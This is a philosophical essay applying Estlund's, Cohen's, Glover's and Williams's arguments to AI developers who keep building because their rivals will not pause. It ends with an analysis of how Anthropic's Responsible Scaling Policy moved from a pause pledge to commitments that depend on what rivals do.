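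## Slice and Patch: a rival's refusal as a fact or as a wrong

An economist estimating carbon leakage needs to know how much more a foreign steelworks will emit, and can ignore whether its owners ought to emit it. The leaders of the November company can't ignore the moral question as easily, because they believe their rivals ought to wait, and if waiting alone would do harm, it is because those rivals refuse. The leaders want to treat the refusal as a fixed fact when they plan and as a wrong when they talk about it. Philosophers have examined whether that is consistent, mostly with examples about surgeons and lazy professors.

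Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes a patient who will die without surgery, though not painfully. The surgery would save him, but it requires one surgeon to cut him open and another to stitch him up. If someone cuts and nobody stitches, he will die in agony. The surgeons, Slice and Patch, are both going golfing, and each would go even if the other stayed to treat him.

Slice shouldn't cut the patient, because nobody will stitch the wound. To cut anyway, on the grounds that cutting is half of a good operation, would be the fallacy of approximation. Patch has nothing to stitch, because Slice won't cut. Each seems right to stay away, given what the other is doing, yet the patient will die, though together they could easily have saved him.

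Estlund presents the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true. It is morally wrong if the patient dies untreated. Nothing is morally wrong unless some agent had an obligation to act differently. Neither surgeon had an obligation to act differently. His solution is to give up the second claim and accept a kind of moral requirement that covers several people's acts without being any one person's obligation. To say there is a "plural requirement" that Slice cuts and Patch stitches means that:

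- if Slice cuts, Patch has an obligation to stitch;
- if Patch stitches, Slice has an obligation to cut;
- it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

Without the last condition, the surgeons would meet the requirement by playing golf, since neither of the first two applies when nobody does anything. But Estlund doesn't define the "ought" in that condition, beyond saying that it isn't an obligation on anyone. This won't satisfy people who think every "ought" must be addressed to somebody.

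They might instead blame each surgeon for being unwilling to operate even if the other would. That criticism seems fair, but it is about the surgeons' attitudes, whereas the patient's complaint is presumably that nobody operated on him.

Zofia Stemplowska, a political philosopher, doubted that the surgeons could save the patient. She compared them with two strangers in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, who can't communicate and can save a life only by pressing the same number. Estlund (2020) answers in *Replies to critics* that the strangers don't know which button to press, whereas each surgeon knows her part and how to do it. AI developers are somewhere in between. If they all accepted that a particular list of security work should come before the next training run, they would be like the surgeons. If each sincerely believed in a different precaution, their failure would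 be partly a failure to coordinate, and a published common standard would help.

The November company also differs from Slice in saying that it would wait if the others did. It is like a Slice who would operate if Patch agreed to come. In that version Patch is at fault in the ordinary way, because Patch could save the patient by agreeing. The company's claim to innocence depends on its really being willing to wait, which is easy to claim when nobody is testing it. If every developer says the same and means it, none of them is refusing, and they lack only assurance about one another.

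### The professor who won't finish

A similar problem can arise for one person acting at different times. Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, and second best to decline and leave it to someone else. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be the worst outcome. Only his own habits would stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to Holly Smith in 1978, though many people know it from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

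Actualists say he should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The two sides can agree about everything he is able to do and still disagree about whether his own predictable failure affects what he ought to do now.

The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. A conscientious professor would have to accept the review, while Procrastinate may decline because he is lazy. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could avoid killing anyone on either day.

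Possibilism has the opposite problem. It implies that Procrastinate should accept, no matter how terrible the results would be if he then didn't write the review, but a sensible friend who knew him would surely advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replied that good advice can be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we say, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Other possibilists say that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and a conditional one to decline, given that he won't write the review.

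Jackson and Pargetter hold a form of actualism that allows both judgements. According to a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they think the right set of options depends on the question we are asking. Procrastinate ought to accept and write if we ask about the whole course of action, but he ought to decline if we ask only about his reply to the request. They must therefore reject the attractive principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Procrastinate can still avoid doing wrong. If he accepted and wrote the review, accepting would not lead to the worst result, so he would have had no obligation to decline.

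A company can be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose its leaders plan to train a powerful model and keep it in-house until the safeguards are ready, but know they would release it as soon as a rival launched something similar. Training it and holding it back would be best, not training it would be second best, and releasing it early would be worst. An actualist would tell them not to train it, so in this case the company's weakness is a reason for more restraint.

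The leaders could also give an outside auditor the power to block the release. According to a third group of views, which the encyclopedia calls securitist, a prediction about your own conduct bears on what you ought to do now only if you lack a certain kind of control over that conduct now. If the leaders could give the auditor this power, they couldn't cite their future weakness as settled. Actualism can also support giving the auditor this power, since it favours steps that would improve later conduct. Possibilism is less demanding here, since it doesn't require a selfish man to read a tedious book tonight that would get him to give to charity tomorrow, because he could give without reading it.

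### Will not and cannot

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do the impossible. This principle doesn't rule out an obligation to do something a person certainly won't do. Estlund says he will never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, although he easily could. In his 2014 article *Utopophobia*, he adds that an act doesn't become more difficult as it becomes less likely.

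Estlund argues that selfishness doesn't excuse people from a requirement, even if they can't bring themselves to meet it. Estlund's example is Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too lazy and selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, which Estlund treats as possible exceptions. Estlund counts people as able to do something when they would succeed if they tried and did not give up too soon. Bill is able to take out his rubbish in this sense, so he still has to. Estlund then imagines a queue of equally selfish people behind Bill, each asking for the same exemption. If Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, theirs doesn't excuse them, even if the queue contains everyone alive.

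Stemplowska proposed a different test: an act is feasible if some incentive would make the agent likely to do it. She had to add an exception for people who refuse on moral grounds, since someone who would not murder for any bribe is still able to kill. Estlund thinks she would need further exceptions, such as one for people who would not dance like a chicken at any price. But if a law threatening large enough fines would make a developer stop, then the developer can stop on either test.

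People sometimes call an action "infeasible" when they could do it but won't. Estlund gives the examples of dinner at eight, when they plan to catch a train at nine, and a purchase that exceeds a budget they set themselves. A chief executive who says a two-month wait isn't feasible may mean that nobody knows how to shut down the project safely, or only that the company has promised investors a spring launch.

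In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, make it less likely and can change over time. They propose a yes-or-no test of whether an outcome is compatible with every hard constraint, and a comparative test of how probable it is given the soft ones. A joint pause by all frontier developers easily passes the first test. It may be improbable now, but a treaty or a serious accident would make it more likely, and a reform that relaxes a soft constraint can be worth pursuing for that reason alone.

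This classification alone doesn't tell anyone which constraints they may cite. A board's reluctance to lose revenue makes a pause less likely, so an outside forecaster should count it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* defends a broad use of the term on similar grounds, pointing out that many ordinary judgements of feasibility concern obstacles that keep people from trying. But the board is making the decision, not forecasting it. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* argues that if feasibility is to guide action, we should look at constraints from the position of the person acting, not a third person's. From that position, other people's choices are part of the circumstances, while one's own choice is still open.

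### Whose refusal?

In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) made a related objection to Estlund. He agreed that "I'm not going to" is no answer to "you ought to", but thought Estlund had neglected cases with more than one agent. Suppose Professor Procrastinate has an assistant who answers his mail. His habits don't excuse him, but the assistant should take them into account and decline the request. Enoch reports that Estlund agreed this was consistent with his own view.

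The November company may therefore treat its rivals' refusal as the assistant treats the professor's habits. If waiting alone would do harm, the refusal counts against waiting whether or not it is wrong, just as a shortage of chips or a change in the law might. Enoch illustrates the point with a drowning child and a lifeguard who won't jump in. A bystander could leave the rescue to a dutiful lifeguard, but has to jump in if the lifeguard won't. The bystander's duty changes because the lifeguard won't jump, and it makes no difference that the lifeguard ought to.

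The same example shows that someone else's failure can increase what we have to do. A developer that expects careless rivals may have to do more safety research than its fair share, or give away results it could otherwise have sold.

Rivals can be criticized even when nobody can make them stop. Estlund describes a parent who can't get his son to school on time because the boy spends too long in front of the mirror. The school requires the son to be punctual, not the parent to make him so, and the son could easily manage it, so the parent would be wrong to call the rule impossible. Similarly, even if the November company can't make a rival wait, that is no evidence that the rival can't wait. Whether the rival deserves blame also depends on what it believes about its own safeguards and whether it, too, would wait if the others did.

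The company can't use its own refusal in the same way. Its head of security may have to plan around a board that won't give up revenue, much as the assistant plans around the professor. But if the board itself says "we can't pause, because this company won't accept the loss", it is citing its own decision as the reason for that decision. G. A. Cohen devised a test for arguments whose force depends on who presents them.

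Some appeals to revenue don't have this fault. The board may predict that investors would withdraw and the company would then have to close its safety team, which is a claim about what other people would do. It may also argue that morality doesn't require it to accept so great a loss. Estlund grants that a theory can be mistaken because it requires too much sacrifice, though he doesn't say how much is too much. To make this argument, the board has to compare its loss with the danger to everyone else, which it doesn't do if it only says "we won't".

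The hardest cases are those where the company helps cause the refusal it cites. Enoch mentions an odd exception to his remarks about "I'm not going to". Some duties depend on others doing their part. If I announce that I won't do my part, and this leads the others not to do theirs, my own duty may disappear. A company that announces it will start in November whatever happens could give its rivals a reason to start too, and could then truthfully say that waiting alone would be harmful.

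Nicholas Southwood pressed Estlund with a similar case, in which Scheming Bill sets up a device, perhaps a robot, that will stop him from taking out his rubbish if he tries. Southwood thought Bill still had the duty he had made impossible. Estlund did not accept this. Either way, Bill was wrong to set up the device, and he should switch it off if he can. A company that has lobbied against a compulsory wait, or has promised customers a launch date to make delay too expensive, is in much the same position. It still has to base its plan on what its rivals will actually do, because ignoring their behaviour would not make the people at risk any safer. But it should also try to undo its contribution to their refusal.

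A company often can't tell how much of a rival's refusal is a response to its own. One way to find out is to make a credible offer to wait if the rival does. Even a small chance of acceptance can matter. In the earlier example of two developers in a race, total risk was 0.150 if both went at full speed, 0.155 if the careful one waited alone and 0.050 if both held back. If q is the probability that a rival would respond to the careful developer's wait by holding back at once, waiting lowers the expected risk when

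0.155 × (1 − q) + 0.050 × q < 0.150,

which holds when q is above about 5 per cent. With those invented numbers, a developer that rounds a 10 per cent chance down to zero reaches the wrong decision. A reckless rival or a decisive loss of position would raise the threshold, and an offer that takes effect only if the rival accepts it avoids most of the risk of waiting alone.

### Planning around a wrong

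Estlund calls a requirement concessive if it tells us what to do given that someone will fail to do what they ought. Enoch uses the term only when the failure is the agent's own. Procrastinate has a non-concessive requirement to accept and write the review, and a concessive one to decline because he won't write it. The concessive requirement applies only because of his failure, and the non-concessive one still applies when he declines. Prudence has the same structure. Someone who saved too little when young should save more now, but they still should have saved more from the start.

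So it is consistent to plan around a wrong without excusing it. In Estlund's example, a society whose widespread and vicious racism was impossible to remove might have exactly the institutions best suited to dealing with it and still be unjust. Similarly, careful developers in an AI race could be right to keep going while the situation as a whole is still wrong.

A developer in that position should do more than carry on. It should choose the best of its remaining options, such as a shorter delay or more security work, just as Procrastinate should decline promptly enough for the editor to find someone else instead of leaving the letter unanswered.

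The company should also be candid about the danger. If Slice is willing to operate but never says so, Patch is less likely to come, and the patient's family might find another surgeon if they knew what was happening. Like the family, governments and customers need information before they can act. They need to know how dangerous the company thinks its model is, and whether it is continuing because a pause would do harm or because it would cost money. A company has an obvious motive to blur those two reasons.

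If Slice is willing to operate, she should call Patch before going golfing. The plural requirement covers only cutting and stitching, so it doesn't oblige her to call, but a call takes little effort and might save a life. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to offer its rivals terms for waiting together and to support laws that would bind it as well as them. This can be expensive, and how much money and influence a company must use to persuade others is as uncertain as the limits of sacrifice in general. But doing nothing would be hard to reconcile with the developer's claim that everyone ought to wait.

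On Estlund's account, if Patch arrives at the hospital ready to operate, Slice can no longer justify leaving by saying that nobody will stitch. Likewise, the company loses its reason for going ahead if its rivals agree to wait, or if waiting alone turns out to be harmless. It therefore has to keep checking whether its rivals still refuse to wait, and stay able to stop. That may mean leaving launch dates out of its contracts and deciding in advance what evidence of a rival's pause it would accept, because if it decides only after a rival offers to pause, it will be under pressure to find the evidence insufficient.

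## The kidnapper and the chemist: the argument that others will build it anyway

A developer that goes ahead because its rivals won't wait will sooner or later have to defend itself to people outside the industry. Its defence may be that somebody else would build the technology anyway. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that part of developers' thinking is "If we don't do it, somebody else will". In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he also mentions the desire to make a lot of money. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

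- The first advanced AI systems should come from the most careful developers.
- Our rivals will build such systems whether or not we do, and less carefully.
- So we should build them.

The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen was interested in arguments like this, which rely on a prediction about what people will do. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, gave the example of a kidnapper:

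- Children should be with their parents.
- This kidnapper won't return this child unless its parents pay him.
- So the parents should pay him.

A friend of the family could make this argument in good conscience. Suppose the kidnapper makes it to the parents instead, changing only "this kidnapper" to "I". The premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. But the parents can now ask the speaker why he won't return the child, and he has no acceptable answer. He makes the second premise true himself, without justification. Cohen adds that the kidnapper's main wrong is the kidnapping, not the speech. The speech may even help the parents by telling them how to get their child back.

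Cohen's interpersonal test asks whether an argument for a policy could still justify the policy when presented by any member of society to any other. The argument fails if it invites a question about some speaker's own conduct that he can't answer. "We should do A because they will do B" may be a good reason for us to do A, but for Cohen it is a comprehensive justification only if they are also justified in doing B.

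Cohen was mainly concerned with the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Its defenders argued that talented people would work harder and the poor would gain. Cohen did not dispute either prediction. But if the rich make this argument to the poor, the poor can ask why the rich would work less at 60 per cent, when they would still be much better off than the poor. The rich can't reply that low taxes are necessary to help the poor, because their own choices make low taxes necessary. Cohen noticed that people in this position tend to avoid the first person. British academics who wanted a pay rise, and were themselves tempted to emigrate, would say "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad".

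An argument that fails the test can still give its audience a good reason to act. Parents often should pay kidnappers, and the poor may be wise to vote for the tax cut. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a contributor recalled telling Cohen that Rawls's principle allowing inequalities that help the worst off was only a compromise with injustice, and Cohen said he thought so too. Similarly, the public might tolerate a careful developer's work without agreeing that AI developers as a group have justified what they are doing.

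### One developer and the whole industry

Unlike the kidnapper, a single developer doesn't make its second premise true alone, because that premise is about its rivals. Some of the industry's harshest critics accept the premise. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or country would destroy the world in its place, and concludes that the world needs a coordinated halt. So the premise that others would build it doesn't settle whether a developer should carry on or spend its efforts trying to stop everyone.

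If five developers each tell the public that the other four would build it anyway, all five statements may be true. But if the developers spoke together, they would have to say "we will build it anyway", which sounds much more like the kidnapper.

Cohen faced the same complication, since no rich person alone makes it true that "the rich" will work less. He compared such a person to a member of a large band of kidnappers, who could truthfully say that the child would stay captive whatever he did. That might reduce his share of the responsibility, but it wouldn't justify his part in the kidnapping. Cohen thought the comparison would hold even if the people involved had never organised into a band.

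Some members of the band still have better answers than others. A member who would gladly release the child and keeps trying to persuade the others has a better answer than one who only wants his share of the ransom. So does a member who stays to make sure the child gets fed, unless he also guards the door.

A developer can also help make the premise true by publishing methods that rivals copy, or by releasing a product that attracts more investment to the field. In Gan's model of three companies competing for a prize, when one company almost stopped its capability research, the other two cut theirs by nearly a third. So nearly a third of the research that the company might have cited as evidence of its rivals' determination was a response to its own work.

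Talk about the race can have a similar effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. The belief that the race is inevitable could be self-fulfilling too, because a company that holds it has little reason to offer its rivals terms, and rivals who hear it have little reason to expect an offer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each builder's best selfish strategy. Confusing the two can lead people to give up on coordination too early.

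Amodei's essay also argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. The law Amodei later asked for would slow every American frontier developer, which would weaken that premise within the United States but not abroad.

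The premise is easier to defend when the rivals are foreign. Cohen gives the example of British governments in the 1960s and 1970s that adjusted economic policy to placate bankers in Zurich. Nobody expected these governments to call on the bankers to behave differently, as they might have called on British citizens.

But the foreigners may be making the same argument. Cohen imagined Soviet generals telling Lithuania's independence leaders to give up because persisting would lead to bloodshed. The Lithuanians could reply that the generals should give up their plan to intervene for the same reason. Each side treats its own intention as fixed and the other's as open to change. An American developer that cites China and a Chinese developer that cites America are in much the same position. If both felt obliged to justify themselves, each would have to explain its own plans as well as predict the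 other's.

### When someone else makes the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

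He gave two reasons for joining anyway. He thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, because a frontier company can, for example, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thinks he could rightly work there even if the company did more harm than good, provided his own work did good.

An employee who says "the company will build it anyway" is mostly describing other people's decisions, so he is closer to the family friend than to the kidnapper. This becomes less true as he gains influence. A new recruit on a safety team can't stop the project, but a senior engineer whose departure would delay it by six months helps make the premise true by staying, and a chief executive can hardly treat the company's plans as outside their control. A financial stake also matters. Carlsmith planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, and acknowledged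 that they would give him a personal interest in its commercial success.

Investors can say that others would provide the money. That is plausible for someone who buys existing shares from another investor, since the company receives none of the money. It is less plausible for a fund that pays for a new data centre when capital is scarce. Investors who back several competing developers are in an especially awkward position, because they are funding the competition that each developer cites as a reason to build.

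Some people who predict a race also have money in it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher who disputes the arms-race account of AI, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called an international safety treaty "fanciful" at about the time he was founding an AI investment firm. His listeners can reasonably ask what he is doing to make his prediction come true, though his financial interest doesn't make it wrong.

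Regulators don't build AI, but they may be able to stop the people who do. A regulator who says that domestic companies will build it anyway is like a police officer who advises a kidnapped child's parents to pay the ransom when he could free the child himself. Foreign developers are outside the regulator's authority, so he can more reasonably treat their plans as given. But his own government may be encouraging them to hurry. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies in 2025 and later published an action plan called "Winning the Race". Foreign governments could easily cite that plan as a reason to remove their own rules.

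### Objections to the test

The most obvious objection is that an argument is good or bad no matter who presents it. Cohen agrees that changing the speaker doesn't affect whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows. But it does change which questions the speaker has to answer, and people overlook those questions when the argument is made in the third person. The test is therefore better for finding a missing justification than for deciding what to do, and a developer could fail it and still be right to continue.

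Many sensible policies also fail the test, which might make it seem too strict. Laws that punish theft rely on the prediction that some people will steal, and thieves can't justify stealing. Cohen accepts this, and thinks it shows only that something is wrong in a society that needs such laws. A careful developer's argument could fail for a similar reason, because its rivals can't justify their conduct, although the developer can justify its own. So when the argument fails, we also need to know who couldn't justify their conduct.

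The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggested to Cohen that the rich could reply that it wouldn't be worth working so hard at a higher tax rate, and that the poor would feel the same in their place. Cohen answered that nobody really knows what the poor would do, and that such predictions don't justify much anyway. A slave needn't be impressed if his master tells him that he would have kept slaves too, had he been born a master. By the same reasoning, a chief executive doesn't justify a decision by saying that anyone else in the job would have made it.

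The rich could also say that everyone may give some extra weight to their own interests. Cohen accepted this too, but doubted that a modest right of self-interest could justify very large inequalities. Such a right seems even less likely to justify exposing others to a serious risk of death. Within limits, I may keep money that would have saved a stranger, but most people would not let me endanger a stranger to earn the same amount.

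### George and the vacancy

Citing a rival can sound more respectable if the speaker would do less harm than the rival. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes the passage for students. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that he isn't keen on such weapons either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

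Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being results from them, seem to have an easy answer. George should take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams doubted this answer and also objected to how utilitarians reach it. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, summarises his two complaints, that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what they fail to prevent others from doing, and that it leaves them unable to keep their integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and utilitarians would have him set it aside because a stranger would do the work more eagerly.

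The older chemist is using what career advisers call the replaceability argument. It measures the harm of taking a job as the harm you would do in it minus the harm that whoever would otherwise have it would do. Suppose George would advance the weapons research by 3 units a year and the zealous chemist by 5. If George declines, the zealot gets the post with probability r, and otherwise it stays empty. Taking the job then adds 3 − 5r units a year on average, so George slows the research only if r is above 60 per cent. The calculation should also include what the zealot does if George takes the post, because he may find a similar job in another laboratory.

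A person who is hard to replace has a weaker excuse for doing harm, but someone who joins an AI company to make it safer presumably hopes to be hard to replace. The excuse and the hope are compatible if a replacement would have done the harmful part of the job just as well but neglected the useful part. Carlsmith believes his background suits him to designing an AI's character, which is the kind of difference from a replacement that he would need. An engineer who trains larger models and expresses concern for safety mainly in conversation would find it harder to point to such a difference.

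Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse, "If I don't do it, someone else will", in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought most of us would be reluctant to accept it from a hired assassin, but he found it very difficult to fault, especially for people who think we should decide what to do mainly by comparing consequences.

Glover distinguished this from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a hundred villagers who are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it even if nobody could detect that share.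 A company that contributes a tenth of the danger from AI therefore can't treat its contribution as zero.

This answers a bandit who says one bean is too little to matter. It doesn't answer one who says another bandit will take any bean he leaves, because if that's true, leaving the bean doesn't feed anyone.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) reports that Glover contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Some critics reply that he should have considered fairness, because failing to do your part can be unfair even if it makes no difference to anyone else. This objection would count against a developer that continued while its rivals paused. It has less force for a developer considering whether to pause alone, because its rivals aren't pausing and so there is no joint effort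 to exploit.

### Three different claims

Someone who says "others will build it anyway" may mean that the harm will happen whatever they do, that someone worse would take their place, or that they would do it better than others would. People often move from one of these claims to another, although each needs different evidence.

If the harm will happen whatever someone does, stopping is pointless, but that isn't a positive reason to build anything. People who make this argument still need such a reason, and it may be money. The argument also works only if their own work adds nothing to the harm, which is more believable of one engineer among thousands than of a company that can be first to build something.

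The argument that someone worse would take my place works only if my taking the job keeps that person out. George's laboratory has one vacancy, so the zealot doesn't get the job if George does. But when a careful company starts building frontier models, its rivals generally stay in business. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careful company's 5 per cent. If the company's system replaces the rival's, the risk falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If both systems are built and their risks are independent, the total risk rises to 24 per cent.

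Doing it better means something different for a company than for George, who would help by being a slow, reluctant weapons researcher. A company that competes at the frontier can't be slow for long, so its claim to do better has to mean that its systems would be safer, by enough to make up for any extra speed. It might be safer than its rivals and still be dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quotes someone who believed Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Carlsmith likewise thought that nobody, Anthropic included, had a plan that would reduce the risk to a level that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept.

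### Goals and constraints

Second-best reasoning applies directly to goals that people try to promote, such as welfare. Many people also believe in constraints on their own conduct, which forbid an act even when it would lead to fewer acts of the same kind. Williams's other example shows the difference. An explorer called Jim arrives at a village where a soldier, Pedro, is about to shoot twenty people but will let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Jim should shoot if the goal is to have as few killings as possible. But a constraint against killing would still forbid him to shoot, even though Pedro will break the same constraint twenty times if Jim refuses.

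So if a developer has a duty not to impose grave risks on other people, it matters which kind of duty this is. In the first-system model, the risk from the careful developer's own system is its chance of finishing first multiplied by that system's danger. With the same invented numbers as before, and an extra row for a developer that drops out altogether, the results are:

| What the careful developer does | Risk from its own system | Total risk |
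|---|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Moves some staff to safeguards | 0.038 | 0.142 |
| Waits while the rival carries on | 0.015 | 0.155 |
| Drops out | 0 | 0.200 |

If the duty is a goal, the developer should minimize the total risk, whoever causes it. It should therefore move some staff to safeguards rather than wait alone. Going at full speed would be wrong because a better option is available.

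If the duty is a constraint, the developer has to keep the risk from its own system below some limit. The limit can't be zero, because that would also rule out driving a car. If it is 0.02, the developer may wait or drop out, but it may not go at full speed or merely move some staff, even though either would leave the total risk lower. Second-best reasoning still applies to the choice between waiting and dropping out, and favours waiting. If the limit is 0.01, the developer has to drop out, and everyone faces a risk of 0.20 instead of 0.142.

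Many people will find that last result hard to accept, since those who might die presumably care more about whether they die than about whose system kills them. Some people who believe in constraints would therefore make an exception when keeping one would lead to a great disaster. To apply that exception, they would have to estimate the outcomes again.

The developer also differs from Jim in whom it puts at risk. Jim shoots one person so that others can live, whereas the people at risk from the careful developer's system are largely the same people it hopes to protect from the rival's. The developer is more like a surgeon, who may expose a patient to one danger to save him from a larger one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar claim in a September 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026). He said the best argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly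 was the need to defend against other AI, but he warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and the patient can get a second opinion. Nobody has asked the people AI puts at risk for their consent, and they mostly have to rely on developers' own estimates of how dangerous their systems are and how much worse their rivals' systems would be. The AI Impacts post imagines a developer telling someone that it needs to risk their family's lives to win. The listener could ask why the developer expects its system to replace a worse one rather than add to it, what it has offered its rivals, and how much of the rivals' hurry is a response to its own.

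## Anthropic's safety policy: from a promise to pause to conditional commitments

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe.

### The pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) announced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It covered models that could directly cause large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting against their designers' intentions. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024),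 describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The same description opens Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before Anthropic removed the pledge.

The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a footnote to the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. Few competitors would fit that description. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, also in a footnote, to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without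 equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. From then on, its restraint explicitly depended on what its rivals did.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credits its framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR. In 2023 METR suggested its own wording for an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its commitments if rivals don't match them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the framework and led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, quotes that wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). A developer could continue if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying. It would have to tell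 its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

A company would be unlikely to use METR's clause lightly, because it would have to tell the authorities that its own product was an immediate danger. That warning would also give governments the information they needed to act.

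### Version 3's argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its introduction gives a short argument for the change, which runs roughly like this:

1. The overall risk from AI depends on what several developers do.
2. What matters to society is this overall risk, not the risk from any one developer's models.
3. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
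4. Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. So a lone pause could make the world less safe, and Anthropic can't commit to the full set of safeguards unless its rivals adopt them too.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a moral claim, which anyone who believes in a strict constraint against endangering others will reject.

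The third and fourth premises are predictions, and the policy offers no data for either. Anthropic doesn't estimate any of the quantities that decided the result in the race model, such as how dangerous its rivals' systems would be. The third premise also looks too strong, since the next rival in line takes the place of a company that pauses, and that rival may be fairly careful.

The fourth premise is more plausible for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stops training for two months keeps its existing models and most of its researchers. After a two-year pause, it might have neither the money nor the models to study the most dangerous systems.

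Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and only that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe. That possibility is a good reason not to promise to pause in all circumstances, but it doesn't show that a pause would do harm in any particular case. Anthropic had not made such a promise before, because the 2024 escape clause already covered careless rivals. The argument therefore also needs a reason why that clause wasn't enough.

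### Company plans and recommendations for everyone

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans and recommendations cover four kinds of dangerous capability. One of these in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon. If its models reach that level, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on access and security controls. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

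Its recommendation for the industry is stricter. Every developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make even a well-funded team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require SL4, a security standard set by the American research organisation RAND and meant to stop thieves working for a state. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had itself promised this kind of security under the old policy.

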